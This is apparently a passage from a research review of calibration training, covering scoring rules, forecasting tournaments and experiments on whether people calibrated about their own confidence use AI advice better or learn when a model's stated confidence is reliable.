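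Some commercial courses combine these methods. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) tested one that takes three to four hours and includes six quizzes with feedback. The course also teaches an exercise called the equivalent bet. Suppose a trainee says she is 80% sure of an answer. She imagines choosing between winning $1,000 if the answer is right and winning $1,000 on a wheel that pays out 80% of the time. If she prefers the wheel, she is less than 80% sure and should lower her number, and if she prefers to bet on her answer, she should raise it. She repeats this until she has no preference, then assumes her answer is wrong, thinks of reasons why, and adjusts again.

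### Scoring rules

Trainers can also score each probability with a rule that gives people no reason to misstate it. The best-known is the Brier score. If someone states a probability *f* that an answer is right, the score is (1 − *f*)² when it is right and *f*² when it is wrong. Lower scores are better. If the person actually believes the answer is right with probability *p*, the score they should expect is

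$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on what the person states, and the second is smallest when they state exactly what they believe. The table shows the options for someone who is really 70% sure.

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
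| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Suppose a reader is 70% sure of an answer and her penalty is the squared distance between the probability she states and the outcome. She expects to lose as much by claiming 90% as by saying 50%, which amounts to claiming to know nothing, and more by claiming certainty. Squaring is essential because without it she would expect to lose 0.42 by honestly saying 70% and only 0.30 by claiming certainty.

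The Brier score measures both calibration and discrimination. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate them:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration term} - \text{resolution} + a(1-a)$$

The calibration term is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Resolution measures how far accuracy at each confidence level differs from overall accuracy, *a*, so it measures discrimination. Ada, Ben and Cora, the three hypothetical readers who each get 75% of their answers right, show how the parts combine.

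| Reader | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0 | 0 | 0.188 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.023 | 0.165 |
| Cora | 0.183 | 0.188 | 0.183 |

Cora scores slightly better than Ada, who is perfectly calibrated, because Cora's high resolution outweighs her poor calibration. A trial that reports only Brier scores therefore can't show whether calibration or resolution improved.

Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, argues that a scoring rule used for training needs other qualities besides rewarding honesty. The Practical scoring rule, a modified logarithmic score, is one attempt at a more intuitive rule. Martin and Mandel (2025) tested it in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, with 610 people in one experiment and 871 in another. Participants chose the more populous of two cities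 and stated their confidence. One group learned after each question whether they were right. Another group also saw their score and, after each block of questions, learned whether they were over- or underconfident overall. Neither group became better calibrated.

Martin and Mandel note that successful training programmes have usually involved intensive sessions with experienced facilitators. This casts serious doubt on the idea that any practice with scores will help.

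### Forecasting tournaments and security officials

The largest trials come from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a Russian missile test. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that the team randomly assigned some forecasters to training that took less than an hour. Trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 11% better than the control group's.

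*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) studied confidence in 494,552 forecasts made by 2,860 people over three years. An hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year. That is an impressively long effect for such short training, but there was little overconfidence to reduce, since forecasters' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about three percentage points across the whole study.

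The training also taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several opinions and to use statistical models where they could. These techniques can improve the forecast itself, so we can't credit calibration training with all of the improvement in Brier scores. The techniques may also explain why earlier analyses, which Chang and colleagues cite, found gains in resolution as well as calibration. A QuALITY reader can't look up how often similar stories end a certain way, and the nearest equivalent is her own record of right answers under the five-minute limit.

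*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) tested a simple warning about overconfidence in a survey of 1,894 military and civilian security officials from more than forty countries. When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. Before answering, a random subset spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost all of them would have scored better if they had been less certain. This group's average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others, and 91% of the improvement came from greater caution.

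Even the officials who read the warning scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge.

### Better judgment or just more caution?

If training mainly lowers confidence, it should improve calibration in overconfident people and worsen it in underconfident ones. Kelly and Mandel's trial of the commercial course happened to test both. They gave 70 Canadian intelligence analysts questions about city populations before and after the course. On some questions, the analysts gave a range they were 90% sure contained the true figure. Their ranges were much too narrow before the course and improved substantially after it. On the other questions, they judged whether a statement comparing two cities was true. They were already underconfident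 on these, and the course made them more so. Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other.

Kelly and Mandel had no untrained comparison group, but practice alone probably does not explain why the analysts became more cautious on both tasks. They conclude that the course made analysts less confident without making them better at monitoring their own knowledge. This may be partly because the course warned about overconfidence far more than underconfidence.

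Bowman and colleagues' participants were underconfident on QuALITY, especially without the assistant, so a general warning about overconfidence would probably have made their calibration worse. Individual feedback would be safer because it can lead people to raise their confidence as well as lower it.

A recent experiment reached a similar result using a model as the teacher. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the chance that images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells. They practiced with predictions from a model that was right 94% of the time, then took a test without it. One group saw cautious probabilities, another saw more extreme ones that matched the model's accuracy, and a third saw only yes-or-no predictions. Calibration improved only in the group that saw cautious probabilities, where expected calibration error fell by 4.6 percentage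 points. That group's resolution did not clearly improve more than the others'. Participants seem to have copied the model's general caution without learning which cells were harder to classify.

Improving discrimination may require different feedback from improving calibration. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, found that feedback on people's own performance reduced their overconfidence. Baranski and Petrusic (1994) instead told people after each trial whether they had judged a difficult perceptual comparison correctly, which improved resolution (discrimination) but not calibration. A QuALITY reader who learns which of her answers were wrong might notice a pattern in her mistakes that a table of confidence against accuracy can't show, such as relying on a passage that merely repeats a word from the question.

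*Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* provides the most encouraging result on transfer. Over eight sessions of a visual task, one group received feedback on their accuracy and another on how well their confidence matched their accuracy. The second group's confidence became more closely associated with their performance, although the two groups did about equally well on the task. The improvement carried over to new images and to a memory test.

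But a change in confidence can carry over to another task even when it isn't an improvement. In *A low-dimensional approximation of optimal confidence*, researchers manipulated feedback to push people's confidence up or down. The shift persisted on a different task, while accuracy stayed the same. A trial that trains people on one task and tests them on another therefore has to check whether their confidence became more accurate, not just whether it changed.

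### Hard and easy questions

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. It occurs because people's confidence falls less than their accuracy as questions get harder.

In their retest, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff measured how sensitive people's confidence was to difficulty by dividing the change in average confidence between easy and hard questions by the change in accuracy. A ratio of 1 would mean that confidence changed as much as accuracy, and 0 would mean that it didn't change at all. The untrained people averaged 0.37, the trained people 0.30 and the researchers 0.60. The difference between the untrained and trained people could easily be chance, but there is no sign that training made people more sensitive to difficulty.

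The trained group may therefore have looked well calibrated partly because the test's difficulty suited them. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that the trainees would be neither over- nor underconfident on a test where they got 63% right. The trainees had scored 67% in their last training session and 68% on the retest. The estimate for untrained people was 78%, so on an easier test they might have looked better calibrated than the trainees.

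#### Is the effect a statistical artefact?

Part of the hard-easy effect, in which people seem underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, can come from how researchers sort the questions. Suppose a reader is right 70% of the time and always says 70%, so she is perfectly calibrated. If a researcher labels the questions she got right as easy and the ones she got wrong as hard, she will seem 30 points underconfident on the easy questions and 70 points overconfident on the hard ones. Sorting questions by how many participants in the same experiment answered them correctly is a milder version of the same mistake, because luck still affects which questions count as hard.

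Lichtenstein and Fischhoff avoided this by setting the difficulty in advance. They assumed that two cities are harder to rank by population when their populations are similar, and sorted the questions by the ratio of the two populations. Participants got 81% of the easy questions and 58% of the hard ones right, and the hard-easy effect was still large. QuALITY's hard subset also avoids most of the problem when new readers take the test, because it was chosen using other people's answers.

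Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also point out that the effect can be seen as regression towards the mean. If difficulty is more closely related to accuracy than to confidence, people will seem overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, asks when poor calibration justifies calling people irrationally overconfident. But even if regression helps explain the effect and a reader's excessive confidence is reasonable, that reader will still overrule a model that is more likely to be right.

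#### Training on easier questions than the test

Suppose a reader trains on QuALITY's easier questions until she is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence. She then moves to the hard subset, where she is right 35% of the time. If her confidence responds to difficulty as weakly as the 1980 trainees' did, it will fall by 7.5 points instead of 25, to 52.5%, which is 17.5 points too high. Suppose she also knows that a model is right on half of these hard questions. She would score 50% by deferring to it, but if she is 52.5% confident in every answer, she will keep her own answers and score 35%.

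The ratio comes from two-option trivia questions, so the exact figures may not apply to reading. People may also respond better to an obvious sign of difficulty. That may be why Bowman and colleagues' unaided participants were underconfident on questions they found hard, since they knew they hadn't had time to read the story.

A trial of calibration training should therefore include some test questions harder than the training questions and some easier. Otherwise, good results might depend on the two sets being equally difficult. People supervising more capable models would constantly face a mismatch in difficulty, because the questions they most needed help with would probably be harder than any they could train on.

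## Does training people's self-confidence make teams more accurate?

Two experiments come close to testing whether calibration training helps human-model teams. Ma and colleagues found that trained people gave more accurate final answers, but they were already more accurate before they saw any advice. He and colleagues found no significant overall effect. Neither experiment used long documents, and newer work has not filled the gap. In late 2025, *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* still described this use of calibration as "relatively underexplored".

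### Predicting incomes

Ma and colleagues' participants saw eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and marital status, and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They also saw a simple statistical model's advice and its confidence in that advice. The model's confidence averaged 60% on ten of the 20 test questions, where it was right six times, and 90% on the other ten, where it was right nine times. It was therefore well calibrated, and it was right on 75% of all the questions.

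In a first study of 94 people without any training, those with larger calibration errors showed more over-reliance and more under-reliance (correlations of 0.34 and 0.40). These correlations were the main reason to try training, but they could easily come from differences in ability. People who are bad at the task will often be overconfident and will also give more wrong final answers, and Ma and colleagues count every wrong final answer as either over-reliance or under-reliance.

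The second study compared three exercises with a control group. Its 241 participants worked without a model.

- **Thinking the opposite.** Before rating their confidence, people named facts that favoured the other answer and gave the likeliest reason they might be wrong.
- **Betting.** People could stake up to ten coins on each answer.
- **Feedback.** People first answered 20 extra questions. After each one they saw the correct answer and whether they had been over- or underconfident, and at the end they saw a chart of their accuracy at five levels of confidence.

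All three groups were more accurate than the control group, but only thinking the opposite and feedback reduced calibration error. Ma and colleagues suggest that losing coins didn't motivate people enough, which is plausible, since ten coins were worth five cents. The bets also had a design problem. A correct answer won the amount staked and a wrong one lost it, so someone who stakes *b* coins on an answer with probability *p* of being right expects to win

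$$b\,p - b\,(1-p) = b\,(2p-1)$$

The expected gain is positive whenever *p* is above 50%. People therefore win the most coins on average by staking all ten on every such answer, whether they are 55% or 95% sure. Unlike the Brier score, the bet doesn't reward them for working out how sure they are.

The control group had the worst calibration, but its members rated their own confidence as more accurate than people in the feedback and thinking-the-opposite groups rated theirs. So asking people whether they need calibration training is unlikely to identify those who do.

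Ma and colleagues chose feedback for their third study because thinking the opposite had made the task more demanding. Of 117 participants, 57 went through the feedback session and 60 saw only a few demonstration questions. Everyone then answered the 20 test questions. For each, they gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw the model's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer.

| Measure | Trained group compared with untrained group |
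|---|---|
| Calibration error | lower |
| Accuracy before advice | higher |
| Accuracy after advice | higher |
| Following the more confident party in a disagreement | more often |
| Switch fraction | no significant difference |
| Under-reliance | lower |
| Over-reliance | no significant difference |
| Accuracy on disagreements | no significant difference |

### Did people use the advice better, or just know more?

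The trained group averaged 78% before seeing any advice, compared with 75% for the model, and their accuracy was not significantly higher after seeing it. Because they already beat the model on their own, beating it with advice doesn't suggest, as it usually would, that the team combined its members' strengths.

Practice could explain their head start. The feedback session gave them 20 more questions with correct answers, which could have taught them which facts predict a high income. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, accuracy at classifying cells rose by about three or four percentage points in all three groups after practice, even though only one group became better calibrated.

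Extra effort could also explain the improvement. In Ma and colleagues' second study, people who placed bets or considered the opposite answer outperformed the control group even though they never learned whether they were right. Ma and colleagues think the exercises made people reason more carefully. Separating these explanations from better calibration would require a comparison group that gets the same practice questions and answers but no feedback about confidence.

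Higher initial accuracy could also explain the fall in under-reliance. Suppose an untrained person disagrees with six of the model's 15 correct answers, and a trained person disagrees with three. If both accept one correction in three, the untrained person rejects four correct answers and the trained person rejects two. Under-reliance falls from 27% to 13%, even though both accept corrections at the same rate.

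Accuracy on questions where the person and the model disagreed is a better test of how well people use advice, because it depends less on how many questions they get right alone. It didn't change significantly, which is weak evidence against the idea that training improved people's use of advice. The evidence is weak because the measure was noisy. If people's errors were independent of the model's, each trained person would have disagreed with the model on only about seven questions.

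Trained people more often followed whoever was more confident, but this may not show a change in how they used confidence either. People who keep their own answer count as following the more confident party whenever their confidence is higher than the model's. Someone who has learned the task will disagree less often with answers the model gives at 90% confidence, because nearly all of them are right. Most of the remaining disagreements will then involve answers it gives at 60% confidence, so a person who keeps their own answer regardless of the model's confidence will usually seem to be following the more confident party.

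The task may also have left little room for better weighting to help. Suppose the model is 90% confident on half the questions and 60% confident on the rest, and its accuracy matches its confidence. A trained person who knows they are right on 78% of each half should defer to the model on the first half and keep their own answers on the second, which would raise their score from 78% to 84%. But many of the questions that are easy for the model are probably easy for people too. If the person is right on 90% of the first half and 66% of the second, the same rule leaves their score at 78%.

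### When the model's confidence is misleading

Trained people made fewer errors than untrained people when the model's confidence was a good guide to whether it was right, but more errors when that confidence was misleading. Ma and colleagues call confidence misleading when the model is wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. If the cutoff between high and low is 75%, as it was when they chose the questions, the model's confidence was misleading on seven of the 20 questions. The model was wrong with high confidence on one of these and right with low confidence on the other six.

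Suppose a person is 70% sure that someone earns more than $50,000, and the model predicts the opposite with 60% confidence. A person who has learned to compare the two numbers will sensibly keep their own answer, but if the model is right, they have rejected a useful correction. The same person will abandon a right answer when the model is 90% confident and wrong.

Better calibration of the model can't prevent this. A model that is right on six out of ten answers at 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated at that level, yet those six answers will all count as misleading. People who follow the more confident party lose some of these questions but should gain more than that on the other 13.

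Practice alone doesn't easily explain the extra errors, since it should have reduced errors on both kinds of question. The extra errors are therefore the study's best evidence that training changed how people used confidence. But the result is based on seven profiles, and a few of them may simply have contradicted the patterns people learned in the feedback session.

Income prediction has little in common with reading a long document. People can take in eight facts at a glance, and the same facts matter from one question to the next, so 20 practice questions can teach them a lot. Each QuALITY story, by contrast, has a new plot and new characters. The trained participants were also slightly better than their model, whereas someone with five minutes to read a story will be far worse than a current model. That reader mainly needs to recognise the few questions on which she shouldn't defer to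 the model, usually without a confidence figure from it.

### Logic questions about a short passage

He et al. used a task much closer to reading comprehension. Their 249 participants read a short argument and answered a four-option question about it. In one example, a physician argues that people in her country get fewer ulcers than people in two similar countries. Her evidence is that prescriptions for ulcer medicine are much rarer there. The task is to choose the additional fact that would most strengthen her argument. A good answer is that ulcer sufferers in her country are just as likely to get a prescription as those in one of the other countries.

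Participants chose an answer, saw the model's answer and then gave a final answer. They did this for two sets of six questions, and the researchers arranged for the model to be right on four in each set. After each set, participants estimated how many of their six final answers were correct.

Between the two sets, all participants answered the same four additional questions. About half received a tutorial that showed them the correct answer to each question and, if they had got it wrong, explained why that answer was right and theirs was not. The others did not learn their results.

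He and colleagues then looked at the 87 people who received the tutorial and had misjudged their score on the first set. Their estimates were off by an average of 1.67 questions before the tutorial and 1.14 after. The table shows how their use of advice changed, separately for the 37 who had underestimated their first score and the 50 who had overestimated it.

| | Underestimators, before | Underestimators, after | Overestimators, before | Overestimators, after |
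|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 73% | 55% | 46% | 51% |
| Accuracy on disagreements | 68% | 44% | 27% | 41% |
| Useful corrections accepted | 68% | 45% | 24% | 36% |
| Right answers kept | 72% | 30% | 29% | 52% |

He and colleagues conclude that the tutorial helped people who had overestimated themselves and harmed people who had underestimated themselves, although the overestimators' gains missed the study's strict significance threshold. They suggest that the underestimators may have come to think they were better than the model, or lost faith in it after seeing its mistakes. Across all participants, the tutorial had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance in the second set, and they think the benefit and the harm may have cancelled out.

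### Regression to the mean

The tutorial may have had no effect on either group. A score on six questions depends heavily on luck. If everyone had a 57% chance of getting each question right and guessed that they got three or four right, people who happened to get five right would count as underestimators, and people who happened to get two right as overestimators. On the next six questions, both groups would average about 3.4 right answers. The underestimators would seem to have got worse and the overestimators to have improved, although nobody had changed. Unusually high or low scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, which is called regression to the mean.

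Luck probably played a large part, judging by the published figures. Participants averaged 57% over the two sets, with a standard deviation of 16 points. If they had all been equally good, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 14 points on 12 questions. Lasting differences between people were therefore small, and a group that did unusually well or badly on the first set should have scored much closer to the average on the second.

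By a rough calculation, regression to the mean alone would have taken the underestimators from 73% to about 60% and the overestimators from 46% to about 55%. They scored 55% and 51%. Regression can therefore explain most of the first group's decline and all of the second group's improvement. Both groups scored a few points below these estimates, so the tutorial may have done slight harm, but chance could easily explain a gap that size in groups this small.

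The improvement in self-assessment has the same problem. He and colleagues left out people whose first estimate was exactly right, so everyone in the analysis started with an error of at least one question but could have an error of zero on the second set. About 124 people received the tutorial, and 37 of them had estimated their score correctly the first time. Including those 37 lowers the average error on the first set from 1.67 to 1.17. If the tutorial did nothing and people's second errors were unrelated to their first ones, the other 87 people would still have averaged about 1.17 on the second set, almost the same as the 1.14 that He and colleagues found. Some people probably do misjudge themselves consistently, which leaves room for a real benefit, but the fall from 1.67 to 1.14 is poor evidence of one.

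He and colleagues also report that better self-assessment accounted for 59% of the overestimators' gain in accuracy. They measured self-assessment as a person's estimated score minus their actual score, so the actual score is part of both measures. If someone estimates four both times while their score rises from two to four, their overestimate disappears even though they haven't learned anything about judging themselves. If everyone's estimates stayed the same, the changes in self-assessment and accuracy would be perfectly correlated.

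If underestimators who didn't receive the tutorial also got worse, and overestimators who didn't receive it also improved, the tutorial probably wasn't responsible. The 2023 paper doesn't report these changes. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2025) have since released the data and code in *User Interaction Dataset for CHI 2023 paper "Knowing About Knowing"*, so other researchers can check.

Comparing everyone who received the tutorial with everyone who didn't avoids the problem, because the researchers did not form those groups from people's first scores. The two groups' accuracy on the second set did not differ significantly (p = 0.12). The tutorial could still have helped some people and harmed others by similar amounts, but the evidence for that comes from the before-and-after figures, which regression to the mean can largely explain.

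The tutorial also made the model look less accurate than it was in the main sets. The model answered only two of the four tutorial questions correctly, compared with two thirds of the questions in the main sets. Someone who took the tutorial seriously might reasonably have concluded that the model was no better than chance at choosing between a right and a wrong answer. Yet participants would have scored ten percentage points higher on average if they had copied its answer every time.

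Like QuALITY, the task has four options and requires careful reading. But the passage is only a few sentences long and stays in view, so the person has all the information the model has. A QuALITY reader with five minutes also has to judge whether a page she hasn't read might change the answer. After receiving advice, He and colleagues' participants estimated only their total score, so the experiment provides little evidence about training people to judge individual answers.

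### Do better-calibrated people gain more from a model?

There is better evidence that calibration helps people who already have it. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, asked 732 people to judge the probability that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. A randomly chosen group saw a model's probability for half the photographs. The researchers used the other half to measure how accurate and well calibrated each person was without help.

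Among people with the same accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 20% more from the model. This is stronger evidence than the correlations in Ma and colleagues' first study because it controls for differences in ability. But the effect is modest. If the model adds five points to the average person's score, a 20% larger gain is one extra point.

Caplin and colleagues did not train anyone, and well-calibrated people may differ from others in ways that training wouldn't change. For example, they may understand probabilities better, which would help them both rate their own answers and interpret the model's percentages. Caplin and colleagues also calculate that eliminating miscalibration would nearly double how much the model narrows the gap between strong and weak performers. Training would achieve this only if newly calibrated people used advice as effectively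 as people who were already well calibrated.

In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) make the much larger claim that adjusting people's confidence could improve team performance by nearly 50%. Their 121 participants read short summaries of company earnings calls, predicted whether the share price would rise or fall, and could change their prediction after seeing a model's. The researchers compared how often participants accepted advice when they happened to be more or less confident, but did not try to calibrate anyone's confidence.

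| When the person and model disagreed | Person more confident | Person less confident |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the model's correct advice | 27.9% | 41.2% |
| Accepted the model's wrong advice | 20.9% | 43.2% |

The figure of nearly 50% is the relative increase, from 27.9% to 41.2%, in how often people accepted correct advice, not in how often they were right. If the model offers a useful correction on a quarter of all questions, accepting 13 more of every 100 such corrections would raise overall accuracy by about three points. But people with low confidence also accepted far more wrong advice. If the model wrongly contradicts the person on another quarter of the questions, lowering everyone's confidence would also lose between five and six points, making the team less accurate overall.

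To get only the benefits, someone would have to lower people's confidence when the model is right and raise it when the model is wrong. Anyone who knew when to do each could tell people the right answer instead. Takayanagi and colleagues acknowledge that perfect control over confidence is unrealistic, but knowing which way to adjust it is the larger obstacle.

Working with a model may also undo the training. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's confidence in their own answers tended to move towards the model's confidence as they worked with it. This can help an overconfident person working with a more cautious model. But a reader who has correctly learned to say 45% after five minutes with a story could become overconfident again while working with a model that is usually 80% sure. A trial would therefore have to measure people's calibration both straight after training and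 while they work with the model.

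## Can people learn when a model's answers are reliable?

People can learn to interpret a model's confidence score within about 50 answers if they find out immediately whether each answer was right. Teaching them which topics a model gets wrong has worked less well, and without feedback they may follow an unreliable model as readily as a reliable one.

### What people infer from a model's reply

Chat assistants rarely give a confidence figure, so users have to infer one from the wording. Steyvers and colleagues found that people do this poorly, with an AUC of about 0.6. Their 301 participants each rated 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o. With GPT-3.5, participants' calibration error was about 29 percentage points, mainly because they overestimated how often the model was right.

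The model's answers were harder to judge in this test than in ordinary use, for two reasons. The researchers chose questions from across the range of model confidence, so participants probably saw more doubtful answers than usual. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the model's most likely answer and then asked the model to explain it, so even a near-guess came with a full justification.

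Longer explanations made people more confident in GPT-3.5's answers but no better at telling which were correct. The long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the briefest replies gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People's AUC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest replies.

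Phrases that conveyed uncertainty were more useful. People's confidence rose steadily as the wording changed from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" to "sure". Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. These ratings were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. The participants had received no training, so some of users' apparent poor judgment comes from information missing from the replies.

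Even so, people's own answers did not improve. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants saw the model's answer before giving their final one, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. The model was right on about half of all questions but only 39% of those where participants overruled it, so they had some sense of which answers were doubtful. But their replacement answers were right only 33% of the time, because they seldom knew enough to find a better one. A QuALITY reader who doubts the model's answer is better placed, because she can use her remaining time to search the story.

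### Learning to read a confidence score

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can learn what a model's stated confidence means when that confidence is misleading. In each of 50 trials, the 200 participants watched moving coloured dots for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether their judgment was correct.

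The simulated AI was right half the time. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of it, which differed in how its confidence related to its accuracy. The table gives each version's median confidence when it was right and when it was wrong, calculated from the published settings, and the participants' accuracy.

| Version of the AI | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | First 10 judgments | Last 10 judgments |
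|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People at first accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers. By the end they had become more selective, accepting 19% of its wrong answers but still 92% of its right ones.

#### How the learning works

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a linear-in-log-odds model. If the AI reports confidence *c*, the person's estimate *v* of the chance that it is right satisfies

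$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The first parameter, *b*, is baseline trust, which raises or lowers the estimate at every confidence level. The second, *w*, is sensitivity to the AI's confidence. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes the AI's confidence at face value, and someone with *w* = 0 ignores it. Someone with a negative *w* treats higher confidence as a sign that the AI is less likely to be right. Participants typically started with a *b* of about 0.6, so they treated 50% confidence as a 65% chance of being right.

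After each answer, both parameters change in proportion to the person's surprise. If *g* is 1 when the AI was right and 0 when it was wrong, then

$$b_{\text{new}} = b + \alpha_b\,(g-v), \qquad w_{\text{new}} = w + \alpha_w\,(g-v)\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The learning rates, *α*, set the size of each change and differ depending on whether the AI was right or wrong. Suppose a person facing the overconfident AI starts with *b* and *w* both at 0.6. The AI reports 90% confidence, which is log-odds of 2.2. The person's log-odds are then 0.6 + 0.6 × 2.2, or about 1.9, so they think the AI is 87% likely to be right.

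The answer is wrong, so the surprise is −0.87. The average learning rates for errors in this group were 0.46 for baseline trust (*b*) and 0.05 for sensitivity (*w*). Baseline trust therefore falls by 0.40, to 0.20, and sensitivity falls by about 0.10, to 0.50. The last row of the table below adds a second answer, also given at 90% confidence, that is right. The learning rates for right answers were 0.29 for *b* and 0.55 for *w*.

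| | *b* | *w* | Estimate at 90% confidence | Estimate at 50% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.60 | 0.60 | 87% | 65% |
| After the wrong answer | 0.20 | 0.50 | 79% | 55% |
| After the right answer | 0.26 | 0.76 | 87% | 56% |

After one error and one success, the person trusts answers given with 90% confidence as much as before but trusts those given with 50% confidence less. Over the whole session, *b* fell to −1.9 in this group and *w* rose to almost 3. With these values, a person would accept only answers above about 66% confidence, which is close to the best cutoff of about 75%.

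Li and Steyvers conclude that people learn most from the most informative outcomes, such as a confident mistake by an overconfident AI. This is plausible, but the learning rates differed between the four groups even though people couldn't know at the start which version of the AI they faced. The rates may partly summarise how each group behaved rather than a strategy people brought with them.

The reversed AI was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of people failed to exceed 60% accuracy over the last 20 judgments, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. The average *w* of those who failed ended close to zero, so they had mostly stopped using the AI's stated confidence, while the successful learners had learned to interpret it in reverse.

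#### What the dots leave out

The two most common colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants had no useful information of their own. The study therefore tests whether people can interpret a model's confidence, but not whether they can weigh it against their own judgment. A QuALITY reader who has learned that an assistant is right 60% of the time when it says "80%" must still decide whether her own answer is more likely to be correct.

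The AI's confidence was also far more informative than a real model's. Someone who knew the best confidence cutoff could have judged 97% of its answers correctly. If its confidence had an AUC of 0.76, similar to the language models that Steyvers and colleagues tested, that person could judge at most about 69% correctly in the same simulation. People would have less to learn, and the feedback would often contradict a correct rule, so learning would probably take far more than 50 answers.

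### Teaching people where a model fails

People can learn which kinds of question a model gets wrong even without a confidence score. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022) taught people this with a few carefully chosen examples, using questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark based on Wikipedia passages.

The selection method assumes that people apply the lesson from a remembered question when a new one resembles it, and otherwise follow their old habits. An algorithm starts with no examples and repeatedly adds the one that would most reduce the team's predicted errors. Each example covers a region of similar questions, and in the main version the right choice, to defer to the model or not, is the same throughout that region. Under these assumptions, the chosen set achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the improvement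 from the best possible set.

The guarantee covers only the selection of examples, not whether real people learn from them. The algorithm also works best when it knows where the person makes mistakes. In simulations with 30 examples, the team's accuracy was about 6 points below ideal when the algorithm had full information, and 13 points below when it lacked information about the person's errors. That information was not available in the experiment with real people.

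In the teaching session, people worked through nine examples. They answered each question, then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. They also saw a similar question to which the same lesson applied, a less similar one to which the opposite applied, and words typical of the region. Finally, they wrote down a rule. After seeing the AI fail on a question about citrus fruit, one person wrote that it was bad at chemistry and flowers but not at geology or geography.

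Mozannar and colleagues compared three groups of 50 people. One received this teaching, one received a simpler version that highlighted important words but did not show the contrasting questions, and one received no teaching. Everyone then answered 15 questions without feedback and could hand any of them to the AI, which was right on seven. The taught groups had their written rules beside them but, unlike the untaught group, couldn't see the AI's answer before deciding.

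The scores below measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Group | All questions | Questions given to the AI | Questions people answered themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected examples | 58.2 | 50.7 | 67.6 |
| Simpler teaching | 52.9 | 48.1 | 56.9 |
| No teaching, AI's answer visible | 57.6 | 57.8 | 57.6 |

People taught with the selected examples did about as well as an untaught group that could see the AI's answers. This result is hard to interpret because there was no untaught group that couldn't see the answers. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that teaching helped people recognise when not to defer to the AI, since they did well on the questions they chose to answer themselves.

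The taught group's decisions to defer to the AI were much less impressive. The AI alone would have scored 46.7, so people who deferred at random would have scored about the same on the questions they handed over. The taught group scored only four points more on theirs. By a rough calculation, they deferred on 60% of the questions the AI got right and 51% of those it got wrong. They may have done well on the questions they kept partly because they knew which ones they could answer themselves.

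#### People who drew the wrong lesson

Only 25 of the 50 people taught with selected examples wrote accurate rules. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad or too narrow, or that concerned the type of question instead of its topic. For instance, one wrote that the AI was good at "people" when it was good only at questions about a narrower group, such as musicians. The remaining 11 wrote rules that the researchers couldn't understand.

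People with accurate rules scored 62.8 overall, and those with inaccurate ones scored 53.5. The difference is statistically significant, but it doesn't prove that having an accurate rule caused the higher score. People who write accurate rules are probably also more careful readers. They scored 13 points higher on the questions they answered themselves, although better choices about which questions to keep could explain some of that.

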